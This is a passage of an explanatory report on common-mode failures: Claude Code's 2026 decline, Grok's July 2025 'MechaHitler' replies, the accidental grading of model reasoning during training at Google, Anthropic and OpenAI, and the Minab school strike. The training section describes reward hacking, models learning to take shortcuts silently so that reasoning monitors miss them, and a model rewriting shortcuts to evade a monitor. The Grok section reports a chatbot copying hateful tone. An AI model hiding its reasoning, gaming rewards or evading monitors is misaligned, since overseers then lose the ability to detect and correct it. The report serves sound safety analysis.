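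| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

According to both the audit and the postmortem, Claude Code got worse in March, and reading less before editing is roughly what one would expect from an agent set to lower effort. Cherny objected that the audit had probably mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Claude Code did stop showing its full reasoning in March, but hiding the reasoning doesn't change the counts of files read and edited.

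The dates fit less well. In the audit's weekly figures, reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default. The logs end six days after the clearing bug began and two weeks before the length limit, so the audit can properly test only the lowered default. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the reported symptoms closely match the three causes, but much of the decline the audit measured came before any of them.

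One possible cause of the February decline is adaptive thinking, a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 that lets the model vary how much it reasons on each turn. Cherny, posting as bcherny, examined five sessions from a user who had complained, all run at high effort. The model had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning the feature off as a temporary fix. One user reported a huge improvement, but another still got poor results. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking. The lower default effort also can't explain why Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft quoted by Nolan, found Claude Code sloppy at maximum effort.

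Another possible cause is that the user's work changed. The audit's percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and nearly 15,000 in the last, and in early March the user went from running at most three sessions at a time to running between five and ten or more. Different projects and less supervision could change the figures even if the agent stayed the same. The audit's most striking figure, which is also its weakest, comes from a script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility. The script intervened 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote it in response to this behaviour, so there may be no earlier interventions only because the behaviour wasn't yet being counted.

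Other measurements are inconclusive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, but gives no details of the method. The same article cites tests by Veracode, another security firm, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%. That difference is little evidence of a decline.

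Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denies that it degrades its models to cope with demand, though it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Lower effort and shorter histories save both computing power and time, so the changes are consistent with either motive. InfoQ also relays two users' unconfirmed complaints that Claude Code passed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than people expected, and that instructions to be brief stayed in the system prompt after 20 April.

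### The promised controls

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build, and that its automated code reviewer would have access to more repositories. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt must now go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, including tests that remove individual lines to measure their effect. Changes that might make the agent less intelligent get a longer trial period and a gradual release. The company also reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

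These measures match the faults reasonably well, although better code review would have caught only the clearing bug. Broader evaluations and gradual releases matter more for the other two changes, which were intentional. As at Cloudflare, gradual releases also need a measurement that changes when the fault occurs. Anthropic says users' reports and reproducible examples finally made the repairs possible, and benvanik proposes monitoring how often people have to correct the agent. In those logs, interruptions had reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls by late March, more than twelve times the early rate. This rate would also rise if people gave the agent harder work, so it would be most useful for comparing customers who have a new version with similar customers who don't.

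The cost of returning to an idle session remained a problem, and in October 2026 Anthropic tried a different solution. According to dsebastien's *Claude Code Prompt Caching*, Claude Code now summarises a long conversation after about 54 minutes without activity, shortly before the cache expires, and the next message sends the summary instead of the full history. This is cheaper, but the agent again depends on what the harness keeps. It may still delete the old function if the summary leaves out that the monthly report needs it.

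## Grok, July 2025: is a chatbot's extremist output the fault of its instructions or its model?

In Claude Code, one added line in the system prompt lowered a test score by 3%. A few lines may have done far more damage to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. For most of a day in July 2025, Grok's public account posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies. xAI blamed the software that prepares the model's input, not the model itself. Critics doubted this, arguing that a well-trained model should not praise Hitler however clumsy its instructions are.

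### Sixteen hours of discarded instructions

When X users write "@grok" in a post, Grok replies publicly in the same thread. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved the bot significantly. By Tuesday 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), it was calling itself MechaHitler, the name of a video game villain. It also repeated antisemitic stereotypes and praised Hitler. In one widely read thread it claimed to recognise a woman in a screenshot, tagged an account and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods.

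Late on 11 July xAI apologised and published an explanation, most of which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update had changed code "upstream" of the bot, which is software that runs before the model. The changed code added instructions that xAI had discarded to the bot's input. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 pm, about 16 hours after the update.

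Engineers then tried the bot with parts of the instructions removed, the method that Anthropic later used on Claude Code's prompt. They blamed three instructions:

- to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the reply
- to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already said

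None of these instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, so the hateful content had to come from somewhere else. According to xAI, much of it came from the threads Grok was replying to. Suppose one user posts a sneer about an ethnic group, another adds a similar joke, and a third tags Grok and asks whether they have a point. The model receives the earlier posts along with the question. Normally it would just assess them, but an instruction to reflect their tone also makes them examples of how to write. Once Grok has answered in that tone, its answer presumably joins the thread and influences the next one. The Daily Dot reported that the replies got worse when people asked Grok to elaborate.

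The coupling factor was the shared system prompt. Every reply by the bot used the same instructions, so the update reached all of them at once. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's abilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that changing a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. The change did not necessarily make every reply extremist, since the same three lines would have had little effect in a friendly thread about football.

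### What had to be present together

xAI's ablations are the main evidence that the old instructions were necessary. After deleting them, the company also simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies and reported that the problem was gone. That is the right kind of evidence, but xAI gave no figures, so nobody outside can tell how often the bot misbehaved with each line or whether one line would have been enough.

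The replies stopped, but this is much weaker evidence because xAI changed several things within days. It deleted the old instructions, restructured the whole system and removed a different line from its published prompt. On the evening of 8 July it also said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

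That announcement suggests that there had been no effective filter between the model and the public. A filter could have kept the worst of the model's output off X, though it would not have changed what the model wrote. Pre-release testing was another possible safeguard. xAI says it tests each model alone and then tests the whole bot, including its system prompt, against the range of personas found on X. But testing a bot with its intended prompt is little help in predicting how it will behave with extra instructions. xAI didn't say whether the 7 July update went through these tests.

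The hostile posts were probably necessary for most of the replies, but perhaps not all, since Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. The model also had to comply with both the instructions and the posts. Musk conceded this on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

So the discarded instructions were a latent fault that the code update reactivated. Most of the replies could appear in public only because the instructions and the hostile posts coincided with a compliant model and a missing or ineffective filter. xAI controlled all of these except the posts.

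### The controls promised in May

Grok had caused a similar scandal two months earlier. On 14 May it began replying to dozens of posts, many on unrelated subjects, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation to require a "specific response" on a political topic, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2025). That case is easier to explain than July's because the prompt specified the subject.

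xAI announced three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. As VentureBeat reported, it would also stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

In July, xAI's public record of Grok's instructions was incomplete. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending politically correct people appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI uploaded these prompts by hand, so they did not necessarily match what the model received. Willison recommends updating the public list automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

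The incomplete list also misled people trying to diagnose the problem. According to PolitiFact, xAI had published instructions over the weekend of 4 July to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, named these instructions as the likely cause, a reasonable guess from the published prompts. Two days later, xAI blamed other lines that outsiders had not been able to see.

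It is unclear whether the review xAI promised in May applied to the July change. The promise covered employees who modify the prompt, whereas the July fault came from a code change that added instructions. A reviewer who checked only prompt edits would have missed it. US lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had put in place since May, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office. xAI did not answer that question in its July explanation, but it promised new monitoring and new steps before release.

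Monitoring worked, but slowly. Staff noticed the replies in the morning and disabled the bot in mid-afternoon, at least three hours later. An automatic shutoff triggered by repeated hate-speech detections would probably have been faster.

### "Independent of the underlying language model"

xAI called the cause independent of the underlying language model. This may well be true in the narrow sense that nobody had changed the model that week, so the trigger lay elsewhere. But if xAI meant that the model's training had nothing to do with the result, the claim conflicts with Musk's remark about compliance and with xAI's own statement on 8 July that it would update the model "where training could be improved". A similar dispute arose in 2026 over whether to blame Palantir's software or what people fed into it for the strike on a school in Minab.

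The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a system prompt, since a small prompt change cannot push other models into racism and Nazism. Willison added that even if the prompt did trigger the behaviour, this showed that xAI took a much looser approach to safety than other companies. Willison's argument is stronger because it holds even if xAI's account of the trigger is entirely correct.

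In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who once worked at Twitter, thought a change in training was the more likely explanation for Grok's output. He compared relying on one line of a prompt to prevent hate speech to attaching an aeroplane's wings with duct tape. He would instead use a separate detector or post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text.

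All three wrote before xAI named the three lines, and they had in mind a milder instruction, which allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were "well substantiated". An instruction to copy the tone of a thread can lead to hate speech much more directly. This weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because a well-trained model should still refuse to copy some tones.

Other explanations, if true, would make xAI's explanation wrong even in the narrow sense. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* describes a theory that xAI had retrained Grok on "divisive facts" that Musk had asked X users to supply. It also reports a suggestion by Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that xAI had quietly started running the Grok account on its next model, Grok 4, before the official launch. Walls's evidence, which is suggestive at best, is that the account answered a question about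 Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and that Grok 4 turned out to look up Musk's opinions before answering some questions. The Daily Dot's report of strange replies dating back to 5 July, two days before the update, also casts some doubt on xAI's explanation, although the prompt changes published that weekend might explain those replies.

### The swap test

An experiment could largely settle whether the instructions or the model was at fault. A researcher would have Grok's model answer the threads from 8 July under both the July instructions and ordinary ones, then repeat the test with other companies' models. The figures below are invented shares of extremist replies that show how to interpret three possible outcomes.

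| Grok, July instructions | Grok, ordinary instructions | Other models, July instructions | Other models, ordinary instructions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 18% | 0.1% | The instructions would upset almost any model |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | The failure needs both the instructions and a weakness in Grok |
| 20% | 15% | 0.2% | 0.1% | The fault lies mainly in Grok's model |

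The test needs the exact model that was running that day, its complete instructions and the full threads, including posts that X has since deleted. It also needs many replies to each thread, because a model's answers vary. xAI could run the full test. An outsider could at least give the three published lines and some invented threads to other models, to see whether they also produce extremist replies.

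No researcher appears to have published the full test, but several have done parts of it. xAI's ablations compare the first two columns, but the company gave no figures. It also said that no other service using its models was affected, which supports the same conclusion. But those services don't usually reply in the middle of public arguments, so they differ from the bot in their inputs as well as their instructions.

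The New York Times tested Grok's political answers as xAI changed its prompts between May and July. According to The Decoder, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right by 11 July, while answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. Prompts can evidently shift Grok a long way, though not on every topic. However, the test covered ordinary political questions, so it does not show how easily a model will praise Hitler.

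CNN's Hadas Gold compared models, but with a different prompt. She tried to get antisemitic remarks out of paid versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and after several attempts had Grok write in a "white nationalist tone", according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*. If the July instructions affected only the bot on X, as xAI says, then Grok could produce such material without them when a user pressed for it.

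The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, ran the same tests on six models between August and October 2025. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* gives Grok the lowest score, 21, compared with 31 for Llama and between 49 and 80 for the other four. Grok's low score fits the critics' view, but the ranking mainly measures how well models recognise extremism, which is a different skill from refusing to write it, and xAI had released a new model since the incident.

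*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers Grok's public behavior over a longer period, with about 1.1 million posts from threads between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. The researchers read these replies and found that in most of them, either a user had asked Grok to play a character or Grok had copied a user's hostile language. One profane reply dates from March, long before the July update, but it doesn't show whether the model copies tone without being instructed to, because the discarded instructions may have been in use then.

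The classifier found no threats or identity attacks in a period that includes 8 July, so the collection must have missed nearly all of the episode. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them. Their sample was also small. They usually collected up to 300 conversations every six hours, which would have given them at most about 800 in 16 hours.

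The second row of the table is the most likely on this evidence, with the instructions as the trigger and a weakly trained model as a condition. The tests of other models are too indirect to rule out the first row. They also don't show whether xAI was unable or unwilling to train a more robust model. The writer Sarah Constantin, quoted by thezvi in *AI #125*, distinguishes a careless company from a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Public pressure may correct carelessness, but an unsolved problem needs research. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, leaned towards carelessness. He complained that xAI had released Grok 4 with no information about safety tests and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Barak acknowledged that he works for a competitor, and Grok 4 was probably not the model behind the July replies.

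Whether the fault lies in the instructions or the model affects which repair will last. Within days of its launch, the most expensive version of Grok 4 gave its surname as "Hitler" because it searched the web for information about itself and found people discussing the earlier scandal. xAI added another instruction telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Willison (2025) records that the company later had to add the words "even when asked". xAI also changed the prompt to address a separate fault, in which Grok 4 consulted Musk's opinions, but acknowledged that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder (2025).

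## A misapplied training penalty that changed a model and weakened the check on it

If the lasting repair for Grok is a better-trained model, that repair depends on training software, which has its own faults and settings. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which one such setting was wrong. A penalty meant to discourage a model from cheating was also applied to the notes the model wrote while it worked, and the model increasingly cheated without mentioning it. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar mistakes when training models they released.

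### Rewards and written reasoning

Reinforcement learning begins after a model has learned to predict text. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, many times. A grader, either code or another AI model, scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the result, so training also rewards the model for passing the test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth) describes an experiment in which the company Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught the models to look in the file almost every time.

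Researchers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought, and Booth compares it to a maths student's scrap paper. It is useful for supervision because a model that takes a shortcut often writes that it is doing so, and a second model can read the text and flag those passages. OpenAI found that monitors worked far less well when they saw only a model's actions and final answers. However, Anthropic writes in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, that it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning is a complete and accurate record.

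Since the reasoning gives so many shortcuts away, it is tempting to let the grader read it too and deduct points. An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes. A pass earns 1 point, and the grader deducts 0.8 if it detects a shortcut. It always detects one that the reasoning mentions, but it detects only 10% of the others, from the code alone. The average scores are then:

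- honest work: 0.4
- a shortcut that the reasoning mentions: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2
- a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention: 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92

At first the penalty works, because honest work scores better than a shortcut the model writes about in its reasoning. But once the model happens to take a few shortcuts without writing about them, training strongly favours those. A factory that fines workers for every accident they report has much the same problem. If the grader cannot see the reasoning, shortcuts score 0.92 whether or not the model writes about them, so training still rewards cheating but does not reward hiding it.

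In March 2025 OpenAI reported experiments showing that training a model's reasoning to meet set criteria could improve performance in the short run, but did not remove all the misbehaviour and could lead the model to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended that developers not apply strong training pressure to the reasoning of their most advanced models.

### Google's training run

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. Google analysed a small run that it had already carried out and that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, three measures changed:

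- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last two figures are percentages of the hacks, not of all tasks.

The 61% does not measure the fall in the number of hacks the model admitted, which was probably much smaller. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, 11 of them silent and 89 open. If the telltale features of its solutions, which rose by 26%, track the number of hacks, the total rose to 126, of which about 46 were silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would then have roughly quadrupled while open ones fell by only a tenth, and the model must also have used fewer or milder words about the hacks it still mentioned. If open hacks had instead fallen by 61%, about 35 would have remained, and since these made up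 63.6% of the hacks at the end, the total would have dropped to about 54. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with the 26% rise in telltale features.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, rather than a general tendency of models to write less about hacking as training goes on. It is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, because the comparison concerns what the model wrote. Training that rewards success might have increased the shortcuts about as much without the penalty.

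Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google considers reading the reasoning one of its most effective ways to monitor models. It therefore avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, and urges other companies to preserve readable reasoning.

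### A better reading from a worse instrument

The table gives invented figures for a model that takes as many shortcuts after training as before. A monitor flags every shortcut mentioned in the model's reasoning and no others.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shortcuts taken | 200 | 200 |
| Shortcuts mentioned, and so flagged | 180 | 90 |
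| Silent shortcuts | 20 | 110 |
| Share of shortcuts that the monitor catches | 90% | 45% |

The team's dashboard shows cheating down from 18% of tasks to 9%. An engineer who knows from earlier tests that the monitor catches 90% of shortcuts may try to correct for the ones it misses. Dividing the 90 flagged cases by 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 shortcuts, half the real number. The correction fails because training has changed the catch rate as well as the flagged count. To notice this, the engineer needs a measurement that doesn't use the model's reasoning, such as a search of the finished code for typical shortcuts. Google's count of solution features served this purpose.

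This case fits the strict definition of a common-mode failure well. The grader is supposed to discourage shortcuts during training, and the monitor is supposed to find any that remain. Both rely on the model's written reasoning, so once the model stops mentioning a shortcut, both can mistake it for honest work. The penalty is the cause, and the reasoning they both read is the coupling factor. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes that coupling. Anthropic's evaluations only missed its serving bugs in 2025, but a monitor weakened in this way reports an improvement.

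This damage is also harder to reverse than the damage from a bad file. Cloudflare restored most of its traffic within an hour of settling on the cause, but a habit a model has learned stays in its weights until further training changes it. The habit may also spread to later models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Anthropic says the earliest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

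The hazard remains when the check uses something other than text. Goodfire proposes to counter cheating by training a probe, a small program that recognises signs of cheating in a model's internal activity, and using its output in the reward. Booth notes that Goodfire has tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. A probe used in the reward comes under the same training pressure as the reasoning did, so a developer would want another check that plays no part in training. Anthropic keeps its main monitors and audits out of training for this purpose, like the held-out test set in an ordinary machine-learning experiment.

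### The same exposure in released models

Google's run was small and did not feed into a product. The other known cases involve models that people used.

| Models | Share of training attempts in which the grader could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first error) | Less than 0.01%, concentrated near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview (second error, shared with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) | About 8% |
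| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

The second error at Anthropic reached three models. It affected office work, a small set of science and engineering problems, and tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, describes an older case. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4 was also exposed to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

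The figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as summarised by Webull, an investment platform. Anthropic says new controls should bring the share below 0.1%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) lists the exposure alongside other process failures. According to Webull, one of these was a bug in the training data that taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours instead of teaching it to flag them. Anthropic caught the bug during training.

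An error affecting 8% of examples should have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests that someone could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received. The chance that such a sample contains no exposed reasoning is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000, though the reader would still have to know that reasoning doesn't belong there. Sampling would almost certainly have missed Opus 4.6's first error, since 100 examples would have had at most a 1% chance of including a case. For rare errors, Redwood Research proposes changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checking whether the score changes. It estimates that one person could have built a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training tasks in advance in a couple of weeks.

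The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when graders see a model's reasoning, scanned its past training runs, and found that some graders had seen it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account of the mistake.

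### How much harm the exposure did

OpenAI's evidence suggests that the effect on its models was small. Letting the graders see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to their scores. OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the company also repeated the training and found the measure unaffected. In further experiments, it deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning, and the properties it tracked did not change substantially. All but one of those experiments exposed more samples than the training of any affected model. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the investigation removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

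Some of Anthropic's results are reassuring too. When researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase, the model solved mathematics problems just as well, so it was not hiding useful information in unusual wording. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, but that these accidents are not the main reason. Anthropic also relied little on readable reasoning in its case that the model was safe.

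But measurements like OpenAI's could miss a small effect that matters. Two versions of a grader with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of attempts, which would hide a 1% change caused by seeing the reasoning. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses points only there. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, where 1.5% of attempts were affected, that would be 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to leave out the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, so the overall measure would stay the same. Redwood Research estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the exposure had suppressed such admissions.

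Anthropic does not know whether its error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for previous models. That rate is still low, and the error is unlikely to be the only reason it rose, because training for the model's immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had the same error. Mythos Preview is also far more capable in general.

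Another Anthropic experiment shows how much repeated feedback can help a model evade a monitor. Researchers took records of shortcuts that the monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every shortcut a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between them, the monitor rated about 40% of the shortcuts below that level. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh, since it does not train against this monitor.

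The findings from Google and OpenAI are probably compatible, because the pressure on a model depends both on the share of attempts exposed and on how strongly the reasoning affects the score. Google's penalty was aimed at shortcuts, which the reasoning often mentioned, while OpenAI's graders gave much the same scores with or without the reasoning. Redwood Research assumes as a rough rule that the two factors multiply. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in scores (measured by standard deviation), ten million attempts would change it about as much as 1,000 attempts scored on the reasoning alone. It is unknown whether 1,000 is enough to do damage, and the answer may depend on the model. Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make them quicker to learn not to mention shortcuts there.

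Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not be enough to protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes two ways in which grading only the final answer can still change the reasoning. A model that learns to give harmless-looking answers may also start to produce harmless-looking reasoning. And because each word depends on the words before it, harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, so rewarding the answers also reinforces that reasoning. Redwood Research thinks this spillover could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental exposure at OpenAI. In Google's comparison run, however, where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

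## The Minab school strike, February 2026: stale data and a warning in an unconnected system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the fullest account so far, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026 carried by the Los Angeles Times. Several military checks before the strike seem to have relied on a single outdated database record, so they could fail together, much like the grader and the monitor in Google's training run, which both read the model's written reasoning.

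### What is known, and from whom

Counts of the dead differ. On 4 March, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) gave Iranian state media's figure of 165. By July, state media were reporting that 168 children and 14 adults had died. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

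Satellite images and video establish most of what happened. At least seven explosions occurred along a strip about 325 metres long that included the school, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. NPR found that a health clinic was also hit, and an imagery specialist it consulted said almost every building in the compound was targeted very precisely. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

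The school building once stood inside that base, which belongs to the naval arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A wall or fence went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. Later images show the school with three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

Nearly everything known about the errors inside the US military comes from anonymous officials. By 11 March, a preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible. An Air Force general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the attack, then led a fuller investigation and submitted the results in April. Centcom still had the report in July, and the Pentagon had not released it when the September account appeared. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*, published later in the year, contains no new findings.

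After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, which would provide another source of evidence. But Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this review by early July. One of Cohen's sources called this damage control. A US official said the independent investigation had replaced the usual review and needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

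### How the school kept its military label

The US military's official source of target data is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, described the database's deficiencies as long-standing. MARS, the system meant to replace it, is years behind schedule.

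The DIA, which is responsible for both databases, sent Centcom data in which a code marked the school building as a military target, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times. Centcom officers used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates. The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to the Los Angeles Times. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, so Iran's navy had been a low priority.

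In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, so the remark never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg report from June. It is not known how clear the warning was. The article says the analyst remarked on changes, and also cites a New York Times report that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. In a letter of 24 July to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that US intelligence had warned that the school should come off the target list, which would have been much harder to overlook than a remark about a new wall.

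Connecting the two systems might not have been enough, because staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years and none of them corrected the database. It is not known what they looked at, but they may have started from the military label and confirmed only that the building was still there.

Old imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake either. Targeting officials reportedly used seven-year-old images, which would date from about 2019. By then the wall had been up for at least about two years, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings. Unless the military's images were much less clear, they should have shown the same things. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that reviewers who did not compare old and new images had little reason to doubt the label. This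 seems too generous to them if their images came from 2019. It is a better explanation for the clinic, which was walled off from the base only in 2022 or 2023.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. Analysts could not update every record in time. According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises a CNN report of 7 July, they started with mobile targets and sites that threatened US forces, and left fixed sites such as the one in Minab until later. Updating mobile targets first helps strikes hit the intended target, because a missile launcher may have moved overnight and a building will not have. It does less to protect civilians, because a building's use can change while its coordinates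 stay correct.

Both databases carried warnings that some records were out of date and needed another check. A target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the flagged targets despite the warnings. Two of the sources said commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

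The warnings concerned the age of the data, not the presence of a school. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), another summary of the CNN report. Much of the target list therefore probably carried similar warnings, and such a common warning does little to identify the one record with a fatal error. Resolving them all properly would also have taken a long time. The military began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017 and needed more than a year to finish the critical ones.

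There was probably time for a quicker check. If an analyst needs half an hour to look at a recent image of a site and search for it online, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or two days for 25 people on ten-hour shifts. Such a check is far less thorough than a full review, but it might well have been enough to identify the school in Minab, which had its own website and whose yard has dozens of children in it in satellite images from December 2025.

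In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

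### The review that did not take place

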